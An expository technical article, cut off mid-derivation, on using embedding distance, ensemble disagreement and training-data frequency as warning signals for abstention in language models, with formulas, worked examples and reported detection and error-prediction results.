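# Out-of-distribution signals for abstention in language models: embedding density, ensemble disagreement and training-data frequency

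## What abstention needs from a warning signal

A language model answers a question by producing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, and it can do this whether or not it learned enough in training to answer correctly. Models rarely decline to answer unless prompted to. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared uncertainty measures on five models, and no model declined a well-posed factual question unprompted.

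Abstention means withholding an answer because it is too likely to be wrong. To do this well, a system needs a warning signal, a number for each question that tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. One old idea is that models fail on inputs unlike their training data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Researchers have proposed measuring how far a text lies from the training data in the model's internal representation, how much separately trained copies of the model disagree, and how rarely the question's subject occurs in the training data.

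### Selective prediction

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formal setting for abstention to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing classification errors against refusals. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener recast the problem as selective prediction, in which a system chooses which inputs to handle and tries to make few errors on them.

A selective predictor has two parts. One part, $f$, produces an answer, and the other, $g$, decides whether to release it. In practice, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out, $g$ usually compares an uncertainty score $s(x)$ for the question $x$ with a threshold $\tau$:

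$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (answer)} & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau \\ 0 \text{ (abstain)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An operator who knows what an error costs relative to a refusal can derive $\tau$ from those costs. Whatever the threshold, two numbers describe the result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of answered questions out of $N$, and set $e_i = 1$ when answer $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is right. Coverage $c$ and risk $r$ are then

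$$c = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} e_i .$$

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that always abstains has zero coverage, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that its risk is undefined because there are no answers to check for errors.

Neither number means much alone. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the other, but it gives right answers to only 4.95%, against 72%. These figures do not settle which model abstains better, because the bolder one might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident 5%. A fair comparison holds coverage fixed.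 Moving $\tau$ from strict to lenient traces a risk–coverage curve $r(c)$, and the area under that curve sums up the score in one number, where lower is better:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\, dc .$$

Developers can also train a model to abstain by rewarding it for admitting that it does not know. Zhang and colleagues compared one such method, TruthRL, with thresholds applied to the untrained starting model, using three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined to answer, the starting model would have got 84.29% wrong. At the same coverage, the share was 59.47% for a threshold on the model's plain log-probability and 84.64% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how widely several sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL still had the lower risk, because the training had also made its answers more accurate. The decision to abstain can therefore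 be made outside the model with little loss, provided that the score is good, and an operator can still adjust it there.

### Three reasons to abstain

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes three reasons to abstain. The question may be unanswerable, because it is ambiguous or asks for something nobody could know. Answering may be harmful, for instance to someone's safety or privacy. Or the model may be likely to get the answer wrong. The first two reasons have nothing to do with the model's knowledge, and abstention as defined above covers only the third. OOD signals are also meant only for the third, since a dangerous or unanswerable question need not be unusual.

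A measure that detects some unanswerable questions can still fail to detect wrong answers. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested several measures on Llama 2 models. Counting hedge words such as "perhaps" in a response identified about half of the unanswerable questions. The same count was barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, averaging 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.69 on that task.

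The reverse can also happen: a signal that is good at finding errors can miss unanswerable questions, and these misses do not count against it as an error predictor. *Why Don't You Know?* removed a key detail from questions with a single right answer, so that nobody could answer them without asking for clarification. The models almost never asked. They chose one reading and answered it, with lower uncertainty scores than for ordinary wrong answers.

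### Out of which distribution?

An input is out of distribution only relative to some reference set. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the choice of distribution to the application. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) distinguish semantic shift, where inputs belong to categories absent from training, from non-semantic shift, where the domain or style changes but the categories stay the same.

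A fine-tuned model has had further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. That dataset is the natural reference set, and whoever did the fine-tuning already has it. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summarization model on BBC news articles. They treated articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as slightly out of distribution, and Reddit stories and chat dialogues as far out of distribution. Even the slight shift could make the model fail. For some CNN articles, its whole summary was "All images are copyrighted".

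The boundary of a distribution can be unclear even when the reference set is known. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened an image classifier's test photographs in three steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step clearly moves the photographs outside the training distribution. If a monitor rejected every photograph at the first step, about four in five of the answers it discarded would be correct.

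A general-purpose model is a harder case. Its pretraining corpus, the text from which it first learned language and facts, is vast, and its developer often keeps the contents secret. The corpus touches on nearly everything, so few questions fall wholly outside it. The clearest exceptions are questions about events after the corpus's cutoff date, a limit that Lang and colleagues stress. For other questions, it makes more sense to ask how thoroughly the corpus covers the subject than whether it covers it at all.

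Researchers who cannot use the pretraining corpus substitute a smaller dataset. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2024) tests two base models and sets aside 1,000 training examples from each benchmark for methods that need reference data. A distance computed from these examples measures how far a question lies from the other questions in the benchmark, but not how far it lies from anything the model learned in pretraining.

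### The three signals

Embedding distance uses embeddings, the vectors of numbers with which a model's layers represent a token or a whole text. Ren and colleagues average the final-layer vectors over all tokens of an input and measure how far this average lies from the centre of the averages for many training inputs, adjusting for how widely those averages spread in each direction. They do the same for outputs. The model already computes the vectors when it answers, so the signal takes little extra computation, but it requires reference data.

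Ensemble disagreement compares several versions of a model on the same input. The versions should agree when the training data determined the answer, and should otherwise differ because of random variation in training. Training many large models from scratch is too expensive, so researchers often train adapters instead, which are small sets of low-rank weight changes added to a frozen model (usually with LoRA). In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) made an ensemble by fine-tuning a model's last layer 14 times with different random seeds. A common measure of disagreement is mutual information, which is high when each version is confident but their answers differ.

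Training-data frequency can be measured without running the model. If a person, place or category occurs rarely in the training text, the model has had few chances to learn about it, so a count of occurrences can serve as a frequency prior, an estimate, made before the model answers, of how likely it is to be wrong. Wen and colleagues list two question sets, PopQA and EntityQuestions, that test models on such rarely mentioned subjects. Counting requires access to the corpus or a stand-in for it.

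All three signals are meant to detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the question itself, and more data does not remove it. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has only one right continuation, so a model that spreads probability over several lacks knowledge. If the prompt is just "Vänern is", many continuations are good, and even a perfect model would spread probability across them.

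*LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library for estimating uncertainty, warns that distance-based methods capture only epistemic uncertainty and so miss ambiguous questions on familiar subjects. The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also fits language imperfectly. *Why Don't You Know?* observes that a user can clarify an ambiguous question, so that uncertainty is reducible after all, and that a question with several valid answers involves diversity rather than noise.

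### AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio

Most studies grade a signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case $x^+$ scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case $x^-$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big).$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The value depends on which inputs count as positives. In OOD detection, the positives are inputs from a different dataset, whether or not the model answers them correctly. In error prediction, they are the questions the model got wrong, wherever they came from. Hendrycks (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated these as two related problems and tested the probability of the classifier's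 top choice as a score for both. One signal on one model therefore has two AUROCs. Abstention needs error prediction, and a high AUROC for OOD detection is no evidence of a high one for error prediction.

Even the right AUROC doesn't show how much a system gains at the coverage it will use. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that gain directly. On ARC-Challenge science questions, having Qwen-7B verify its own answers, instead of relying on their average likelihood, cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. With errors limited to 10%, coverage rose from 0.9% to 46.3%.

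AUROC also requires a sharp line between right and wrong, which summaries and translations do not offer. Vashurin and colleagues object that studies have drawn that line arbitrarily, which makes their results hard to compare, and prefer the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one rejects outputs in order of their score, most suspect first, and plots the average quality of the rest against the share rejected. The area under this curve is then set against the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always rejects the worst output next:

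$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{signal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

A PRR of 0 means the signal does no better than chance, 1 means it matches the oracle, and a negative value means it tends to reject the better outputs. Details of the calculation vary. *Why Don't You Know?*, for instance, calculates PRR only up to 75% rejection, on the grounds that no practical system would refuse nearly everything.

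### Ten questions

Suppose a model fine-tuned on human medicine receives five questions about human medicine and five about veterinary medicine. A distance score ranks them from 1, closest to the fine-tuning data, to 10. The model gets two difficult questions wrong in each group. It answers the other three veterinary questions correctly using what it learned in pretraining.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
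|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | human | human | human | human | human | animal | animal | animal | animal | animal |
| Answer | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every veterinary question scores above every human one, so all 25 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC for OOD detection is 1.0. Error prediction instead compares each of the four wrong answers with each of the six right ones, which makes 24 pairs. The wrong answers at 2 and 3 each outrank one right answer, and those at 8 and 9 each outrank five, so 12 of the 24 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.5. The PRR, averaged over the ten possible levels of coverage, is 0.03. If the operator puts the threshold between the two groups, the system answers five questions and gets two wrong, a risk of 40%. The risk is the same when it answers all ten,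 so halving the coverage does not reduce it.

A little algebra shows what would have helped. Let $p$ be the share of wrong answers that fall in the unfamiliar group and $q$ the share of right answers that do. If the signal separates the groups perfectly but orders questions at random within each, its expected AUROC for error prediction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q).$$

In the example, $p$ and $q$ are both 1/2. If the model had missed one human and three veterinary questions, $p$ would be 3/4, $q$ would be 1/3, and the expected AUROC would be 0.71. A perfect OOD detector predicts errors only to the extent that the model does worse on unfamiliar inputs.

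Guérin and colleagues ran a version of this test on real image classifiers, using the known dataset labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector. In some experiments, the OOD images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for, so every answer on them was wrong. The detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in the median experiment, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the OOD images were blurred, brightened or pixelated instead, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

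### The baseline: sequence probability and perplexity

Any new signal has to improve on something that the model already provides. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product over an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens is the sequence probability:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x).$$

The lower it is, the more suspect the answer. Papers often call this baseline MSP, for maximum sequence probability, and use $1 - P(y \mid x)$ or $-\log P(y \mid x)$ as the score, which rank answers identically. Long answers score badly by construction. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66, while twenty such tokens give 0.12. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens. Its logarithm, which gives the same ranking, is

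$$-\frac{1}{L} \log P(y \mid x),$$

and it is the same for both of those answers.

The sequence-probability baseline looks crude but is hard to beat on short answers, and Vashurin and colleagues criticize many studies for omitting it and comparing their methods with weaker baselines. In their tests, its PRR was 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters but only 0.26 for the longest outputs, where the best method, based on agreement among sampled answers, scored 0.64. *Why Don't You Know?* finds a similarly narrow margin on short factual answers. On questions with one right answer, sequence probability had a mean PRR of 0.580, compared with 0.644 for the best of 16 methods. On questions with several valid answers, sequence probability dropped to 0.417. If a model knows $N$ equally good answers, each gets a probability of about $1/N$, so the uncertainty score rises to $\log N$ even though the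 model knows the answers. The baseline also requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, do not expose.

A signal can carry some information about output quality and still fail to detect OOD inputs, as perplexity did in the experiments of Ren and colleagues. Its AUROC for telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones was 0.424, worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar articles. On BBC articles, perplexity's rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.256, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is full agreement. On chat dialogues, which are far from the fine-tuning data, the correlation fell to 0.068. Perplexity is weakest on the inputs furthest from training, where a separate measure of distance has the most room to help.

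## Measuring distance from the training data in embedding space

Ren and colleagues developed their distance scores on models in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning that one network does both, but the scores are calculated the same way.

### Mahalanobis distance

If an input has $L$ tokens, and the encoder's final layer gives them the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_L$ of $d$ numbers each, the input's embedding is

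$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i .$$

An output's embedding is the average of the decoder's vectors over the output tokens. To build a reference, one runs several thousand training texts through the model and computes the mean $\mu$ of their embeddings and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new text is

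$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

The name often refers to the square root of this quantity, but leaving it squared does not change the ranking. If the reference texts vary along independent directions $u_j$ with variances $\lambda_j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{MD}(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\big(u_j^\top (z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j},$$

so a step away from the centre counts for more in a direction where the reference texts hardly vary. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the mean is zero and the variances are 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre in the ordinary sense. Their MDs are $4/4 = 1$ and $4/0.25 = 16$.

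Computing $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ amounts to fitting a Gaussian distribution to the reference embeddings, and MD is closely tied to the probability density $p(z)$ of that Gaussian:

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{MD}(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

Only the first term depends on the text, so ranking texts by MD is the same as ranking them from most to least probable under the Gaussian, which is why papers often call these methods density-based. The average MD of the reference texts is $d$, so a raw score means little unless it is compared with the same model's scores for familiar texts.

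Ren and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the training inputs and another to the human-written outputs paired with them. The input score can be computed before the model writes anything, while the output score can detect a failure in the generated text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) applies the method to decoder-only models by averaging over the tokens of the generated answer, and fits the reference distribution on each task's own training split. It recommends interpreting the result as a measure of familiarity rather than of the model's confidence.

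### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A text can be far from the reference data in ways that have little to do with the task, because it would be unusual in any collection. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad background dataset:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z).$$

If $p_0$ is the background density, RMD equals $2\log\big(p_0(z)/p(z)\big)$ plus a constant. It is high when a text is much more typical of the background than of the reference data. In the two-dimensional example, let the background also have mean zero, with a variance of 4 in both directions:

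| Point | MD to reference | MD to background | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| (6, 0) | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The background data varies widely in the second direction and the reference data does not, so RMD keeps nearly all of the distance of (0, 2). In the last row, the point (6, 0) is three standard deviations from the centre of both datasets, yet it gets the same RMD as (2, 0). RMD can therefore miss a text that is far from both datasets.

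Ren and colleagues used C4, a large crawl of English web pages, as the background for summarization tests, and ParaCrawl, a crawl of paired English and French sentences, for translation tests. They ran the model on these texts and embedded its outputs, so they didn't need human-written summaries of web pages. These outputs also contain the kinds of flaws that unfamiliar inputs tend to cause, which makes the background differ more from the reference.

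### A classifier, nearest neighbours and a robust Gaussian

A classifier can also be trained to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. Ren and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and used its raw output (the logit) for "background" as the score. They show that the two approaches coincide when both Gaussians have the same covariance, because the squared terms in RMD cancel and leave a linear function of $z$, which is what logistic regression computes. When the covariances differ, RMD can separate groups that no linear classifier could, such as those in the example above, which are both centred on zero and differ only in spread.

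MD relies on an assumption about how embeddings are distributed, which Lang and colleagues call strong. Nearest-neighbour distance does not need that assumption. It scores a text by the distance from its embedding to the $k$-th closest reference embedding, with $k = 1000$ in Ren and colleagues' tests, but the system has to store the reference embeddings and search them for every query.

Robust density estimation also fits a Gaussian, but first reduces the embeddings to their main directions of variation. It then estimates the covariance from the most tightly packed subset of reference texts, so that a few outliers do not distort it. The score is the MD in this smaller space. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method from text classification.

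### Detection on summaries and translations

The summarizer that Ren and colleagues tested was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on BBC news. They fitted the reference and background Gaussians to 10,000 texts each and measured how well each score separated BBC articles from other material. These are the AUROCs for OOD detection:

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
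|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output nearest neighbour | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Output classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Every distance score detects Reddit stories and chat dialogues almost perfectly, so the methods differ mainly on news from other publishers. Averaging perplexity over ten runs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, raised its AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles only to 0.497. The classifier performs best on news, but its scores for news from other publishers largely overlap with those for Reddit and chat. RMD scores for other news fall between those for BBC articles and those for Reddit and chat, which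 is more useful to an operator who still wants to summarize CNN articles.

The second model translated English into French, and each Gaussian was fitted using 100,000 sentence pairs. Input RMD had AUROCs between 0.798 and 0.969 on eight of nine test sets, which included the Koran, film subtitles and Reddit comments. On the ninth, a set of legal texts, input RMD scored 0.389, worse than guessing, and the best score from any method was only 0.511. Ren and colleagues suggest this was due to shared vocabulary, since 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal set also occurred in the training data, the highest share for any test set. The failure was harmless because the model translated the legal texts better than its own held-out data.

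These figures depend heavily on experimental details. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments with 100,000 reference texts. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.417 and input MD 0.690, close to the original values, but output MD fell from 0.944 to 0.627. Part of this drop may be due to a difference in procedure. Ren and colleagues fitted the output Gaussian to human-written summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues describe embedding summaries that the model generates. In translation, perplexity's AUROC on information-technology texts rose from 0.343 to 0.913 in the rerun, which trained its translator for 100,000 steps instead of two million. Averaged over eight test sets, perplexity slightly outperformed output MD in the rerun, 0.723 to 0.715.

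Vazhentsev and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance (MD) with disagreement among models. They trained ensembles of five translation models and five summarization models, and also tested a question-answering model. The unfamiliar inputs came from other domains or languages, or were familiar inputs with the words shuffled. MD detected them better than the ensembles did in most settings, and its advantage was greatest when a model assigned high probability to a wrong output. For example, an English-to-German translation model given French tended to copy the French into its output with high probability, and most ensemble scores then did worse than chance at detecting the unfamiliar input. The question-answering model answered "Bucharest" when asked in English for the capital of Romania, but produced fragments of words when asked in Russian. On a scale from 0 to 1, MD rose from 0.02 for the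 English question to 0.94 for the Russian one, while the ensemble's total uncertainty fell from 0.67 to 0.20.

Computing distance also took much less time than running an ensemble. On one translation test, a single model took about 830 seconds and the ensemble about 9,500, while MD added roughly 150 seconds to the single model's time. Ensembles did slightly better in a few cases, such as detecting Reddit comments sent to an English-to-Russian translator. Robust density estimation was less reliable than plain MD, and its input version performed poorly when BBC news was the reference set.

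### What one Gaussian and one average leave out

A Gaussian has a single peak, but reference data may form several clusters. Suppose half the reference texts lie at −3 along some direction and half at +3. The mean is 0 and the variance is 9, so every reference text has an MD of 1. A text at the empty midpoint has an MD of 0, so it is scored as the most familiar even though it is unlike anything in the reference set.

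Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (*RAINPROOF*, 2022) plotted the encoder embeddings of translation models and found several clusters of this kind. They proposed scores that use only the model's next-token probabilities. One measures how far those probabilities are from uniform, and another finds the reference text with the most similar average probabilities. When the domain changed, such as from everyday sentences to medical or parliamentary text, MD had an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.85 and 0.86 for the two new scores. MD came closer on changes of language (0.92 against 0.95 for the better of the two) and on unexpected types of dialogue (0.84 against 0.86).

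When the reference data has labels, the usual remedy is to compute a separate mean for each class. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for harmful prompts, computes one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, with a shared covariance, and takes the distance to the nearer mean. Summaries and open-ended answers don't have classes like these. Nearest-neighbour distance can handle clustered data without needing labels, but it did not consistently beat MD in either Ren and colleagues' tests or the rerun.

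Averaging over tokens loses information before any distance is computed. Hofmann and colleagues give an example with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no score based on the average can distinguish them. Their method, AP-OOD, learns from the reference data which tokens to weight more heavily. On the summarization test's inputs, it raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.690 to 0.975. At a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, plain MD also accepted 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while AP-OOD accepted 13%. The gain in translation was much smaller, from an average AUROC of 0.710 to 0.748.

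### Choice of layer and background data

The formula can use embeddings from layers other than the last, and the choice can determine whether the score works. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested several options on an English-to-Russian translator, using speech transcripts as the unfamiliar text. Averaging the encoder's final-layer vectors gave an AUROC of 0.86, and averaging across all layers gave 0.78. Using all layers but taking the largest value of each coordinate instead of the average gave 0.13, which is close to a perfectly reversed ranking. On Reddit comments, however, averaging across all layers was slightly better than using only the last one (0.75 against 0.72).

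Research on a related problem suggests that the best layer in decoder-only models often comes before the last. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of Qwen3 models to detect false answers. The best layer varied with the model and dataset but was typically between the middle and the end, around layer 25 of 36 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Those classifiers learn from answers labelled true or false, and the same labels can be used to find the best layer. A distance score has no labels, so an operator without examples of the inputs it should catch has no direct way to find its best layer.

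Fine-tuning also changes the embeddings. Lang and colleagues describe experiments by Uppaal and others in which models that had not been fine-tuned on the reference data detected large shifts better than models that had.

RMD and the classifier also depend on the background data. Ren and colleagues replaced ParaCrawl with sentences from C4 and concluded that the choice mattered little. For input RMD, eight of the nine AUROCs moved by 0.05 or less, but the ninth, for the legal set, fell from 0.389 to 0.269. Both backgrounds were broad web crawls, so this was a mild test. Hofmann and colleagues consider the choice of such data crucial because it determines where the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar falls. If the inputs in use differ from the background data, that boundary may be in the wrong place.

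### Mathematics and trajectories through the layers

Embeddings reflect wording better than mathematics. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that "2+3+4=?" had a similarity of 0.65 to "8-0+9=?" but 0.83 to the algebraic "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?", apparently because it shares more tokens with the algebraic expression.

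Answers are even harder to tell apart. The sum 1 + 3 and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 both equal 4, and most answers consist of digits and a few symbols. Across seven kinds of mathematical task, the answers used on average 58 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, while samples of translations of similar total length used about 2,000. Wang and colleagues call the resulting overlap of output embeddings "pattern collapse". Including the worked solution steps in the output did not solve the problem. With each of five branches of mathematics in turn as the reference, the AUROC for detecting another branch ranged from 0.40 to 0.92.

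Their alternative follows the embedding through the network. Two problems may end in nearly the same place after taking different routes. The method fits a Gaussian at every layer $l$, computes the text's distance $\text{MD}_l$ there, and averages the changes between neighbouring layers:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left|\text{MD}_l - \text{MD}_{l-1}\right| ,$$

where $L$ is now the number of layers. The motivation came from Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. A few layers after the 20th, the embeddings of familiar problems changed less from one layer to the next, while those of unfamiliar problems continued to change a good deal.

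Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 360 arithmetic word problems and tested it on five other sets of word problems and five branches of more advanced mathematics. On the other word problems, the average AUROC was 0.603 for input MD, 0.445 for output MD and 0.926 for the trajectory score. On advanced mathematics, the figures were 0.759, 0.749 and 0.988. The trajectory score is sensitive to how it is computed. A variant meant to smooth out irregular trajectories improved detection of advanced mathematics in the smaller GPT2-XL, but with Llama2-7B it reduced the AUROC on word problems to 0.570.

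### Distance in general-purpose decoder-only models

In the Llama 2 tests, the fine-tuning data provided a narrow reference set. To test a general-purpose model, researchers must find text unlike its pretraining data. Darrin and colleagues used BLOOMZ, a multilingual model whose developers had not specifically trained it on German, and asked it to translate German along with languages it knew. MD detected the German with an AUROC of 0.66. Simple scores based on token probabilities reached at most 0.59, and the best new score reached 0.71. All of these are well below the results for specialized translators.

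Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a small decoder-only model, Pythia-160M, but still list large language models as an open problem. They note that the training data is secret and broad, and that training runs through several phases with different data, so it is unclear which distribution should be the reference.

One workaround is to choose a reference set for the application instead of using the pretraining data. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) did this with Qwen3-0.6B and four other small models, using ordinary messages as the reference set and toxic messages, spam or attempts to bypass safeguards as the OOD group. Some apparent successes reflected text length. A score adapted from earlier work on internal states detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when spam and ordinary messages were matched by length.

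Saghir also found distances that ranked inputs backwards. He described each input with nine numbers summarizing how its representation changed from layer to layer, and computed a Mahalanobis distance from them. On hate speech, with lengths matched, a classifier trained on labelled examples of those nine numbers had an AUROC of 0.644. The distance had 0.444, so hateful messages tended to look more normal than ordinary ones. The explanation lies in how the average distance of a group $G$ with mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$ breaks down:

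$$\mathbb{E}_G[\text{MD}] = (\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \text{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C).$$

The first term is the distance between the centres, and the second is the spread of the group. The hateful messages were centred away from the reference mean, but they were so similar to one another that their small spread more than offset this distance. For example, if one-dimensional reference data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD group has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, the average MD is 1 for the reference data and only $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ for the OOD group. If both are Gaussian, the AUROC is about 0.41.

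The ranking was also backwards on two new datasets, with AUROCs of 0.467 for toxic comments and 0.435 for ironic tweets. It was in the right direction for spam (0.818) and for attempts to bypass safeguards (0.777), in tests where the features were selected without the task's own labels. In ten further evaluations, five scores were clearly better than chance and five were inconclusive.

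## Whether embedding distance predicts wrong answers

Distance scores recognize unfamiliar text well when the reference set is narrow, but they are much less reliable at picking out bad answers.

### Human ratings of summaries

Ren and colleagues compared their scores with human judgement. Their BBC-trained summarizer wrote 100 summaries for each of four sources, and three paid raters scored every summary from 1 to 5. The median of the three scores became the summary's rating. The measure of agreement was Kendall's rank correlation:

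$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A pair of summaries is in the right order when the one with the more suspect score has the lower rating. (Tied ratings require a small adjustment.)

| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
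| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output MD | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Output classifier | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Entailment score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

The entailment score comes from a separate model that estimates whether a summary follows from the article. With 100 summaries per source, a $\tau$ within about 0.13 of zero could easily be chance. Input RMD therefore has no clear relation to quality within any of the four sources, yet it predicts quality better than perplexity does when all the summaries are pooled.

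Output distances do better on the unfamiliar sources. On chat dialogues, output RMD reaches 0.314, while perplexity is nearly useless. Ren and colleagues note that poor summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from the human-written summaries in the reference set. An input distance cannot detect these failures.

The table also shows that a score's accuracy at detecting OOD inputs is a poor guide to how well it predicts errors. The output classifier was the best of the output scores at telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, with an AUROC of 0.989, but it has the lowest pooled correlation with quality. The entailment score did worse than chance on the same detection task, with an AUROC of 0.440, yet it is the best predictor of quality on BBC articles.

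### How pooling creates a correlation

A score can have no relation to quality within any dataset and still have a strong one when the datasets are combined. Here are invented numbers for four news summaries and four chat summaries, in order of distance from the reference data:

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | news | news | news | news | chat | chat | chat | chat |
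| Quality | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Among the news summaries, three of the six pairs are in the right order and three in the wrong order, so $\tau$ is 0. The same is true of the chat summaries. But in all 16 pairs with one summary from each source, the chat summary is both more distant and worse, so the pooled correlation is $(22 - 6)/28 = 0.57$.

Withholding the four most distant summaries raises average quality from 5.5 to 7.5. A rule that withheld every chat summary would do the same without computing distance. If the system received only news, withholding the more distant half would leave the average at 7.5.

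The real data has the same structure. The 400 rated summaries form 79,800 pairs, and 60,000 of these compare summaries from different sources. Ignoring ties, the pooled correlation is therefore

$$\tau_{\text{pooled}} \approx 0.25\,\tau_{\text{within}} + 0.75\,\tau_{\text{between}},$$

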